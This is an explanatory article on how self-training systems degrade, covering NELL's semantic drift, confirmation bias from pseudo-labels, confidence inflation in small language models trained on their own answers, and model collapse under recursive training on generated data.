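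In the cardGame category, web spam about casinos led NELL to promote strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". As the category's precision fell to zero, its number of new beliefs more than quadrupled. Weighted by the number of beliefs promoted, the average precision of the fourteen predicates in successive thirds was 92%, 83% and 59% with cardGame, and 95%, 87% and 89% without it.

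The sample suggests that the decline was concentrated in certain predicates, but cardGame alone does not explain it across the whole knowledge base. NELL had 178 predicates, and card games accounted for at most 8% of the false beliefs it promoted in the last third.

A sudden increase in new beliefs may be a warning that a predicate is becoming inaccurate, although fourteen predicates are too few to establish a rule. Only four of the fourteen gained more beliefs in the last third than in the first. Three of these, cardGame, productType and teamWonTrophy, were by then the least accurate of the fourteen. The fourth, restaurants, stayed about 90% accurate. Most of the accurate predicates gained beliefs more slowly, as one would expect once the program had found the easy names.

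### How browser cookies became baked goods

One error can be traced step by step through NELL's modules. NELL correctly placed cookies in its category for baked goods. But on web pages, "cookies" can also mean the small files that websites store in a browser, and these pages often include instructions to check that "cookies are enabled in" the browser's settings.

The pattern learner inferred from the belief about cookies that "X are enabled in" was a sign of baked goods. It used this pattern to find "persistent cookies", a type of browser file, and proposed it as a candidate baked good. The word-form classifier had learned from the same category that phrases ending in "cookies" usually name baked goods, so it gave the candidate a high probability. The Knowledge Integrator promoted the candidate because two modules supported it.

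The design depended on the modules making different mistakes. If two modules are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. Here the errors were related because both modules had learned from the word "cookies", so the integrator counted one ambiguous word as two pieces of evidence. The exclusion check would have blocked the phrase only if NELL had already placed it in an incompatible category.

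The belief that started this error was true, as it was in Li and colleagues' chicken example. Once NELL promoted "persistent cookies" to a belief, its modules had another example supporting the faulty pattern and the misleading word ending. *NELL*, a 2010 Carnegie Mellon University news page, describes how NELL labelled internet cookies as baked goods, setting off a "domino effect" of mistakes in that category.

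A later error came from word endings alone. NELL's category for positions in sports teams had many correct members, such as "quarterback" and "first base". Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2018 that NELL had also come to place phrases ending in "layer" there with high confidence, including "defence layer" and "cloud layer".

They do not explain how this began, but a plausible source is the word-form classifier, which learned from fragments of words as well as whole ones. Mitchell's slides list the endings "otel" and "riott" (evidently from Marriott) among its strongest clues for hotels. The word "player" ends in "layer", so a few correct phrases containing "player" could have taught the classifier to accept clouds as positions. Some phrases with this ending do name positions, and NELL had no easy way to detect that most do not. More generally, according to Mitchell's slides, a program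 without supervision can measure whether its beliefs agree with each other, but not whether they are correct.

### The first corrections

NELL's precision kept falling for a while after the 67-day run. According to the project's October 2010 overview, reproduced on the website History of Information, the knowledge base held roughly a third of a million beliefs after about six months, with an estimated precision of 71%. Precision was 90% to 99% for three quarters of the predicates, but between 25% and 60% for many of the others.

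In that overview, the researchers wrote that they were still trying to understand why NELL improved on some predicates and got worse on others. In June they began reviewing each predicate every few weeks, for about five minutes at a time. A spot test in July estimated the precision of the whole knowledge base at about 87%.

That increase does not show that NELL had learned to read better by the same amount, because removing bad beliefs raises the precision of a knowledge base immediately, even if the modules have not improved. *Never Ending Learning*, a set of slides by Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues from October 2010, reports that 45 of the 182 predicates needed major correction at iteration 100. One quick remedy was to delete everything NELL had added to a predicate after a chosen iteration.

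The slides also show that the earliest entries in NELL's list of emotions included shame, guilt and regret, which it found with patterns such as "tears of X" and "heart filled with X". By iteration 100, NELL had 2,636 supposed emotions and 490 patterns. Recent entries at that point included "policy relevance", "split personality" and "change", and recent patterns included "big vote of X" and "other countries have expressed X".

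Some of those patterns are easy to understand. Countries express regret and sympathy, which are emotions, but they also express "full support", another recent entry. This is the same kind of drift that Komachi and colleagues described for photos of tourist sites. However, NELL was also running out of common emotions to add. By 2018 it had added "cavilingness" and "nonopprobriousness", rare words that don't obviously come from a drifting pattern.

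### Testing old versions of NELL

Unlike the 67-day study, the evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2018 tested how well NELL could read at different points in its history. They could restore earlier versions because a saved copy of the knowledge base was enough to reconstruct what NELL had learned by the date it was saved.

They chose twelve versions, from iteration 166 to iteration 1,026 in November 2016. For each one, they retrained NELL on the saved knowledge base and had it read web text. NELL then ranked its 1,000 most confident predictions for each of 31 predicates (18 categories and 13 relations). They left out any prediction that had ever received human feedback, so that a version would not get credit for repeating a correction.

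People then checked 50 predictions per predicate from each version: the top ten, 20 drawn at random from ranks 11 to 100, and 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000. Different versions often made the same predictions, so people checked about 11,000 beliefs in total.

The score was mean average precision, which Kiso and colleagues also used to compare seeds, and it rose over the period. Mitchell and colleagues chart the results without printing the individual values, but all of them lie between 0.25 and 0.6. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier form of the evaluation, covering ten of the twelve versions. In the most recent of those ten, 85% of the top ten predictions for each predicate were true.

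These scores depend partly on how many true answers exist. Mitchell and colleagues found precision well above 95% over 1,000 predictions for rivers and body parts, but well below 50% for pairs of countries and their capitals. The world has only about 200 countries, so unless variant names make up the difference, a list of 1,000 capitals must be mostly wrong. NELL had the same problem with planets, where it kept searching for more and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida".

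Poor coverage of neighbouring categories also caused errors. NELL often proposed computer scientists from other fields as machine learning authors. Mitchell and colleagues thought it would do better if it also had to learn categories for those other fields, since the people in those categories would serve as counterexamples.

By July 2017 the knowledge base held about 117 million beliefs, but that total uses "belief" more loosely than the 67-day study did. Only 3.81 million, or about 3%, had high confidence, meaning that one module gave them at least 0.9 or that several had proposed them independently. This is almost the same as the promotion rule of 2010, so 3.81 million is the number to compare with 242,453. The other 113 million were closer to what Carlson and colleagues had called candidates. Neither evaluation measured the precision of all 3.81 million. The project seems to have faded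 soon afterwards. In early 2019, users of the *NELL* forum on Google Groups reported that the project's web server was unavailable.

### Why new beliefs got worse while reading improved

The two evaluations seem to conflict largely because they counted different things. Carlson and colleagues measured the precision of beliefs that NELL had newly promoted, so a fact it found in January did not count again in March. Mitchell and colleagues had each version produce its best predictions from the text as a whole, so a later version could score well by ranking common facts correctly, even if NELL had found them years earlier.

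The precision of a program's new beliefs can fall even as the program gets better at reading. Suppose that in its first year a program is right on 90% of the common names it reads and 40% of the rare ones, and that by its fifth year it is right on 95% and 60%. In the first year it adds mostly common names, so close to 90% of its new beliefs are true. By the fifth year it has already found the common names and can add only rare ones, so only 60% of its new beliefs are true.

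Carlson and colleagues attributed the decline partly to the increasing difficulty of the material NELL faced. NELL relied on seeing the same information many times, so it tended to find frequently mentioned facts early, and it collected most country names in its first few hundred iterations. The researchers also wrote that mistakes led NELL to learn further mistakes, and the cookies example shows how that happened.

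The 67-day study doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the decline, because the precision of new beliefs would fall in the same way whether the remaining facts were harder or the modules had become worse. Even the card games are ambiguous. Spam clearly misled NELL, but the number of card games is limited, and a program that keeps adding more after finding them all will be wrong every time. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test the versions from iterations 22 and 66 on the same text, as Mitchell and colleagues later did with other versions.

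The later tests start too late to show whether NELL recovered from its early decline without help. The 67-day run ended at iteration 66, and the earliest version in the 2018 evaluation comes from iteration 166, around October 2010. By then the researchers had deleted many bad beliefs and labelled others as wrong, so the rising scores come from a system that people had already repaired.

The 2015 results show the effect of those repairs. On its top ten predictions, the version from iteration 166 did better than the versions from iterations 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues thought this was probably because an unusual burst of human feedback just before iteration 166 had temporarily improved NELL. If they are right, its accuracy fell again when people corrected it less, and then took several years to recover. This resembles drift, though the tests do not show which mistakes caused the fall.

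The long-term rise has several possible causes as well. Human feedback became less frequent over the years but did not stop. The team also added modules that searched the web for evidence about particular names, examined images, and represented names as lists of numbers learned from text. In 2010 NELL was learning 531 functions, such as how to recognise a city from its name. By 2018 it was learning more than 4,100, with many more constraints between them. The new modules could have improved the knowledge base even if the original ones had stopped learning.

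The test material changed too. Mitchell and colleagues tested every version up to November 2014 on web text from that month, but tested the 2015 and 2016 versions on the web as it stood in those years. Some of the difference between the last two scores and the earlier ones could come from this change in test pages.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that NELL learned to read better over time, and their results support that for the system as a whole, including the people who corrected and extended it. Measuring how much of the improvement came from self-training would require a second copy of NELL with the same modules and text but no human feedback after the start, which the published evaluations don't include.

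## Why confidence rises when accuracy does not

NELL gave every candidate a probability, and for two of its four modules that probability could rise without any new evidence. The pattern learner and the list reader both used the formula

1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of accepted patterns (for the list reader, page templates) that find the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give 0.9375. A single module needed a probability above 0.9 to get a candidate promoted, so the fourth pattern made the difference.

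The formula, which Carlson and colleagues describe as a heuristic, would be right if each pattern had an even chance of being wrong and the patterns failed independently. All four would then fail together only about 6% of the time. But NELL learned its patterns from its own beliefs, so several of them could come from the same mistake. Suppose NELL promoted "persistent cookies" as a baked good, then learned four patterns, such as "X are stored on your computer", from web pages about browser settings. If the phrase "temporary files" fit all four, it would score 0.9375 as a baked good. These patterns are right or wrong together, so they should count as one, with a score of 0.5.

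NELL relied a good deal on this kind of evidence. In the 67-day run, it promoted 48,786 beliefs on the pattern learner's evidence alone and 51,987 on the list reader's alone, together about 42% of the total. The promotion rule required each of these beliefs to have at least four patterns or four templates supporting it. Carlson and colleagues do not report how many of those patterns and templates shared an origin.

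Double counting is one cause of confidence inflation, a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. Training neural networks on their own answers can have the same effect, even though they don't count patterns.

### Hard labels and confirmation bias

Lee's digit reader, described earlier, converted a probability of 0.6 for "3" into the label "3", which researchers call a hard label. In standard training, the network's raw score for each option changes in proportion to the target minus the current probability. The target for "3" is 1, so its score rises in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while the score for "8", which has a target of 0 and a probability of 0.3, falls in proportion to 0.3. If the probability of "3" rises to 0.7, its score still rises in proportion to 0.3, and the increases stop only when the probability reaches 1.

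A soft label uses the network's original probabilities as the target. If the network gave "3" a probability of 0.6, the target is also 0.6. The difference is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the network's confidence doesn't change.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They define "confirmation bias" as a network training on its own wrong predictions, becoming more confident in them and then resisting correction. To measure it, they tracked how far the network's probabilities for the images it got wrong were from equal probabilities for every class. The network's confidence in these wrong answers rose sharply during training.

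Soft labels worked better than hard ones but did not solve the problem. The network still fitted its own errors, and the training objective included a term that pushed each prediction towards a single class, because training could otherwise get stuck. Two further changes helped much more. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, so the target for any class is rarely 100%. The other change puts at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100. Without that rule, a batch contained about one when only 500 images had human labels. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

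| Training method | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labelling was probably worse than no self-training. A network trained on only those 500 images had an error rate of 43.6%, although that figure comes from a different test set and training with more image augmentation. With 4,000 labels, the same kind of network had an error rate of 19.3%, so pseudo-labelling clearly helped when there were enough human labels to counterbalance the network's own.

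Many later methods train only on pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds a threshold. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) describes one such method, FixMatch. A threshold helps only if confidence tracks accuracy. Confirmation bias undermines this relationship because wrong labels gain confidence during training, and some will cross the threshold.

A majority vote can also serve as a hard label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run in which a small language model trained on difficult mathematics problems, using its own most common answer to each as the label. The share of attempts that agreed approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

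### Five rounds on a small language model

The most detailed measurements of this effect in a language model come from *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, the same 3,000 trivia questions in each of five rounds. In each round, the model answered every question once and then trained for two passes on its own answers, right or wrong. The next round started from the resulting model. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times with different random numbers.

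They tested each version on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training set, and measured its confidence as the probability it gave the option it chose. The original model was already very overconfident. It got 57.3% of the questions right with an average confidence of 96.3%, so its confidence had little room to rise.

The researchers calibrated the model before self-training began. They used half of the test questions to find the temperature, about 10.5, at which the model's confidence best matched its accuracy. After five rounds of self-training, they applied the same temperature and measured the model's average confidence minus its accuracy on the other half. They call this difference calibration drift. A positive drift means that self-training has made the model overconfident.

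| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Calibration drift | about 0 | +4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Entropy of its own training answers | 0.293 | 0.117 (fifth set) |

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (a word or part of a word), and is zero when the model is certain. By the fifth set of training answers, entropy had fallen by 60%.

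The changes in accuracy and AUROC were small and within the noise. Sumit and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly changed the model's temperature and left most of its knowledge alone. But among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, the number of right answers fell from 104 to an average of 96. AUROC did not reflect this drop because it gives every pair of right and wrong answers equal weight. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically significant drop in all three runs. New errors are worst among the most confident answers because people and select steps are most likely to accept those answers.

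The drift had still done little practical harm after five rounds. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. It was 9.0 points with the original temperature and 8.9 with a temperature refitted on labelled questions, so refitting would have barely improved calibration. Some attempts to prevent overconfidence caused much more drift than the loop itself.

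### Why exact samples should change nothing

If a model draws its answers exactly according to its own probabilities, the average effect of training on them is zero, so the training does not, on average, make the model surer of its answers. Sumit and colleagues prove this, as do Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to answer y. Training on y changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises log p(y) fastest, written ∇log p(y). To find the average change, weight each answer's direction by how often the model produces that answer:

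average change = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), so the two p(y) terms cancel:

average change = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to 1, whatever the parameters are.

A question with two possible answers shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. When it draws A, training pushes A's score up by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When it draws B, training pushes A's score down by 0.8. The upward pushes are four times as frequent but a quarter of the size, so the average change in A's score is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

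Training on sampled labels therefore has, on average, the same effect as training on soft labels. In the digit example, the hard label is always the most probable answer, so training applies the smaller pushes toward that answer without the larger pushes toward other answers that would balance them.

### How truncation and repetition break the balance

The loop that Sumit and colleagues studied departs from exact sampling in two common ways, the first of which is truncation. Language models usually generate text with a setting called top-p, here 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the model always picks it. Training raises that token's score by 0.04 each time and never lowers it, because the discarded tokens are never sampled.

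Truncation also reinforces itself. At the start, one token was so probable at 73% of the model's steps that top-p discarded all the others. After five rounds, this happened at 90% of steps. Zhang and colleagues show that training never entirely stops pushing down the probabilities of discarded tokens, because their target is exactly zero, which a model with finite scores can't reach.

Second, the model draws one answer to each question and trains on it twice. The balance holds only for a fresh draw from the current model, and by the second pass the model has already moved towards that answer.

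Training repeatedly on the same answers can raise a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. As an extreme case, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2 on each of 100 questions. It samples one answer to each question and trains on those answers until it has memorised them. It is then certain of A on about 80 questions and certain of B on about 20. If A is the right answer to every question, the model is still right about 80% of the time, but it is now certain of all its answers, including the 20 or so that are wrong.

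To separate the two causes, Sumit and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much of the model's entropy remained from one round to the next.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p 0.95 | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass over all the answers | 94.4% | 3 |
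| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% | 1 |

With both departures removed, entropy stayed flat, as the proof predicts. Sumit and colleagues attribute most of the sharpening to repetition and the rest to truncation. But in the third row, training twice on half of the answers, which takes as many steps as training once on all of them, already accounts for more than half of the improvement from 79.5% to 94.4%. So part of the benefit of a single pass comes from training less, and part from not repeating answers.

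A model's calibration can still change when its entropy stays flat. The one-pass, exact-sampling version finished with a calibration drift of −7.3 points, so it had become underconfident on the multiple-choice test even though its uncertainty when writing answers had stayed the same. This was a single run, but it suggests that one kind of confidence is not a reliable stand-in for another.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, also changed when it trained on its own unmodified samples. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests this happens because samples match the model's probabilities only on average. Any finite batch contains slightly too many of some answers and too few of others, so training on it changes the model, and the samples drawn earlier no longer match its current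 probabilities.

### Keeping only the confident answers

By the same reasoning, a select step that keeps the answers the model is most confident in should make confidence inflation worse. In the two-answer example, a filter that kept A and rejected B would leave only the updates that raise A's probability.

Sumit and colleagues tested this by comparing training on the more confident half of each round's answers with the same amount of training on a random half. Selecting by confidence gave a drift of +4.6 points, against −0.3 for the random half, and the model lost entropy faster. They ran the confidence-based version only once, with one selection rule, and they present the result as a warning rather than as established.

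Other researchers have proved that filtering by confidence can prevent model collapse when a fixed copy of the original model scores several candidate answers. The two findings are compatible because the fixed copy's confidence does not rise over successive rounds, and because a method can preserve the quality and variety of a model's output but still leave the model overconfident.

### What the remedies change

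Researchers have proposed several ways to stop self-training from damaging a model, many of them on the theory that overconfidence does the harm. Sumit and colleagues tested what these methods do to confidence itself:

- **Truncated cross-entropy** skips any token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9.
- **An entropy bonus** rewards the model for spreading its probability over more options.
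- **Focal loss** gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. With an exponent of 2, for example, a token at 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its usual weight.
- **Two samples per question** trains on two exact samples, which often differ where the model is unsure.
- **Reference data** replaces half of the model's answers with the correct answers supplied with the questions.

Each figure in the table is an average over three runs, measured after five rounds. The last column gives the ECE with the temperature fitted at the start.

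| Method | Drift (points) | AUROC | Accuracy on most confident fifth | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% | 9.0 |
| One pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% | 9.1 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% | 8.0 |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% | 14.7 |
| Two samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% | 11.2 |
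| Half reference data | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% | 19.2 |

One pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus all kept the model's temperature close to its starting value. None significantly improved AUROC over the standard loop, though one pass and truncated cross-entropy protected average precision. Focal loss and two samples per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. No method changed accuracy by more than about a point.

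Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently makes it more confident, while shifting weight towards tokens it is unsure of makes it less confident. One pass weakens the first effect without adding the second, whereas focal loss adds a good deal of the second. The probabilities that minimise focal loss are also known not to be the true ones, which fits this result.

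Training on reference data overshot the most, leaving the model underconfident. A correct answer from outside often contains tokens to which the model assigned low probability, so training on it probably shifts probability from the model's most likely tokens to a wider range. The model's entropy rose by 31% per round, nearly tripling over four rounds. At the starting temperature, its average confidence fell to about 38%, while its accuracy was 57%.

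Anyone who had not calibrated the model first would have drawn the opposite conclusion. Without the temperature correction, the original model's confidence was 39 points too high, so any reduction in confidence looked like progress. Reference data reduced the uncorrected expected calibration error (ECE) by 7.2 points by making the model somewhat less overconfident, but it also made the existing temperature correction badly wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user recalibrates.

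### Resetting the temperature without labels

If self-training mostly changes the temperature, one number per round should be enough to correct it. The usual way to find that number needs questions with known answers, which a self-training system may not have. Sumit and colleagues used a method that needs them only once:

1. Calibrate the original model on labelled questions.
2. Record its average entropy over the answer options on a set of test questions.
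3. After each round, run the new model on the same questions, without their answers, and choose the temperature that restores the original average entropy.

For example, if self-training has doubled all of the model's raw scores, a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related but more complex method, which adjusts a fine-tuned model's temperature to align its predictions with those of the model before fine-tuning.

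It worked nearly as well as refitting the temperature on labelled questions every round. ECE for focal loss fell from 14.7 points to 9.4, compared with 9.1 using labels, and for reference data from 19.2 to 7.4. The results were within one point of the labelled method for every version of the loop except label smoothing, which probably changes the shape of the model's probabilities as well as their sharpness.

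Focal loss still discriminated better than the standard loop after this correction, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699. Combining focal loss with the correction gave better ranking than ordinary self-training, with about the same calibration error. But some of this improvement may come from weaker training. Before the correction, focal loss had an AUROC only 0.022 higher than a model trained on half of the answers, and three runs are too few to rule out chance.

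The method depends on accuracy staying roughly constant, because it restores the original level of uncertainty even if accuracy has changed. Had accuracy fallen from 57% to 40%, the corrected model's average confidence would still have been about 57%. So the method can undo confidence inflation of the kind Sumit and colleagues observed, but it can't detect whether a model has learned false answers.

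There are other reasons to be cautious about the whole study. The comparison of remedies uses one small model and 600 multiple-choice questions, and confidence in open-ended answers may behave differently. The differences in AUROC are only 0.02 to 0.04, and the significance tests are not corrected for the number of comparisons. Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test the hypothesis that calibration worsens before accuracy does, which one run in three supported. They drew the distinction between temperature and discrimination after seeing the data.

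They repeated the recalibration test, but not the comparison of remedies, on a model with 8 billion parameters. After training on reference answers alone, that model had an ECE of 24.7 points at its original temperature. Matching entropy reduced this to 5.7, slightly better than the 5.9 they got with labels.

### Overconfidence without retraining

A model can also become overconfident while its parameters stay fixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then write feedback on their own answers and revise them over several rounds. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise with each round, and by the fifth, the models' most confident answers had become less accurate. How overall accuracy changed depended on the model and the prompt. With simple prompts, the 7-billion-parameter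 model's accuracy fell steadily, while the other's dipped and then improved.

Huang and colleagues tested a version with fine-tuning, but confidence also rose in the versions that used only prompting. Those involved no training, so neither repeated fitting nor truncated training data can explain the rise. One possible cause is that the model treats its earlier answer as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user.

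Huang and colleagues compared recalibrating before the first round of self-improvement, after every round, and once at the end. In their abstract they favour recalibrating after every round, but in their results and conclusion they report the lowest ECE from recalibrating at the end. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the other two schedules led to higher ECE than self-improvement with no recalibration. The detailed results are more reliable than the abstract, and they fit what Sumit and colleagues found, since a correction made at the start goes out of date as the model's confidence changes.

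### When sharpening helps

Zhang and colleagues at Apple deliberately broke the balance of exact sampling, and their models improved. They had six models with 4 to 30 billion parameters each write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not check whether any program worked, then trained each model on its own output. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved the most, from solving 42.4% of the problems in a coding benchmark on the first attempt to 55.3%. The other five gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

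Two changes to the samples had opposing effects. Truncation removed improbable tokens, as in the small model's loop, while a higher sampling temperature evened out the probabilities of the tokens that remained. At a point in a program where only one token makes sense, truncation leaves little else, so training makes the model more confident in that token. Where several approaches would work, more tokens survive, and the higher temperature keeps the probability spread among them. Adjusting the original model's temperature without any training reached 43.5% at best, because a single temperature has to apply to both kinds of point.

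The gain did not depend on the programs being correct. In one test, Zhang and colleagues doubled the sampling temperature and turned off truncation, and about 62% of the samples contained no usable code. Training on the samples still raised the model's score to 48.1%.

These models trained for one round, and sharper probabilities made them more accurate, so some of their extra confidence was justified. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and entropy but not calibration, so their results don't show whether confidence rose more than accuracy, which rose by 13 points.

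## Training on text that models wrote

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on its own output once, and the models improved. Most of the worry about synthetic data (training data generated by a model) is about repeating this process. When each new model trains on text from the previous one, small errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the result "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data, known as its tails. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

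Other researchers use the term differently. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few typical examples, output that becomes uniform, and flaws that each model picks up from its predecessor and amplifies. The same experiment can count as collapse under one definition and as a success under another.

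### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to finite samples, limited models and imperfect fitting, and consider finite samples the main cause. Suppose a word makes up one millionth of the original text and each generation trains on a million words. The next dataset should contain the word once on average, but it has a 37% chance of not containing it at all. A model that learns word frequencies by counting would then give the word a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it.

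Common words last much longer than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a word with λ appearances in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. A word with 100 appearances therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 generations.

A model that is too simple to match the distribution of its data makes errors even with unlimited data. If the data have two peaks and the model is a single bell curve, the model will place much of its output in the gap between the peaks. If this is the only source of error, the error appears in the first generation and doesn't grow, because each later model only has to fit a bell curve to a bell curve.

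Imperfect fitting means that training does not find the best version of the model. Generating the data can add errors too. Diffusion models make images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They usually stop slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, which leaves a little noise in the images. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, proved that this leftover noise causes a lasting shift away from the real data under repeated training, even if every model learns perfectly. The shift affects fine structure most, so two peaks in the data can blur into one.

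### Why a bell curve shrinks

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each generation draws n samples from the current distribution, fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, and discards the old one.

Let σ² be the current curve's variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The samples' average squared distance from that mean is also σ², in expectation. But the new fit measures distances from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them. This lowers the result by the squared gap between the two means, which averages σ²/n. So

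expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ of the original. With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with certainty. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose the variance either rises by half or falls by half each time, with equal chances. Its average does not change, but one rise and one fall leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of it. Over many generations, the variance shrinks in most runs but grows so large in a few that the average stays the same. For n = 100, a typical corrected run keeps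 about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, and a typical uncorrected run keeps about 13%.

Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations before the variance becomes small grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples per generation. A curve refitted to a million samples each time would take roughly a million generations to lose most of its spread. Finite sampling can still remove rare words quickly, but it is unlikely to explain why a language model's general quality falls within a few generations.

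### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To make the next dataset, they split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and kept the continuations. They then fine-tuned a new model on this text and repeated the process for nine generations.

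The researchers measured perplexity on real articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly.

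Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The output had become more predictable overall, but it also included sequences that the original model would almost never have produced. Blocking repeated phrases worsened performance, roughly doubling perplexity.

Some of the narrowing may come from the researchers' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out many of the less probable ones, as top-p truncation does. The larger objection is that the main experiment discarded all the human-written text after the first generation.

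### Replacing the data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared discarding old data with keeping it. The difference is clearest in linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Each model learns from T examples with d input variables and random noise of variance σ², then labels the same inputs for its successor, with fresh noise. If each generation's labels replace the last, the expected error of the nth model is

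σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If every generation trains on all the data so far, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The ith batch makes up a fraction 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit 1/i as much, and squaring that gives the term 1/i².

Keeping old data also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the benefit by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a method that discards the old data but each time generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the first model's. The last two columns are approximate, and the last one is for comparison.

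| Generation | Replace | Accumulate | Replace, with growing synthetic sets | Only real data, same total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.2 | 0.01 |

Larger synthetic sets slow the growth in error but don't stop it. Each generation takes a random step away from its predecessor, and the squared size of that step is inversely proportional to the sample size. If sample sizes grow linearly with the generation number, the squared sizes add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, report the general rule from earlier work by Xu and colleagues that a chain using only the latest synthetic data needs datasets that grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to keep the error bounded.

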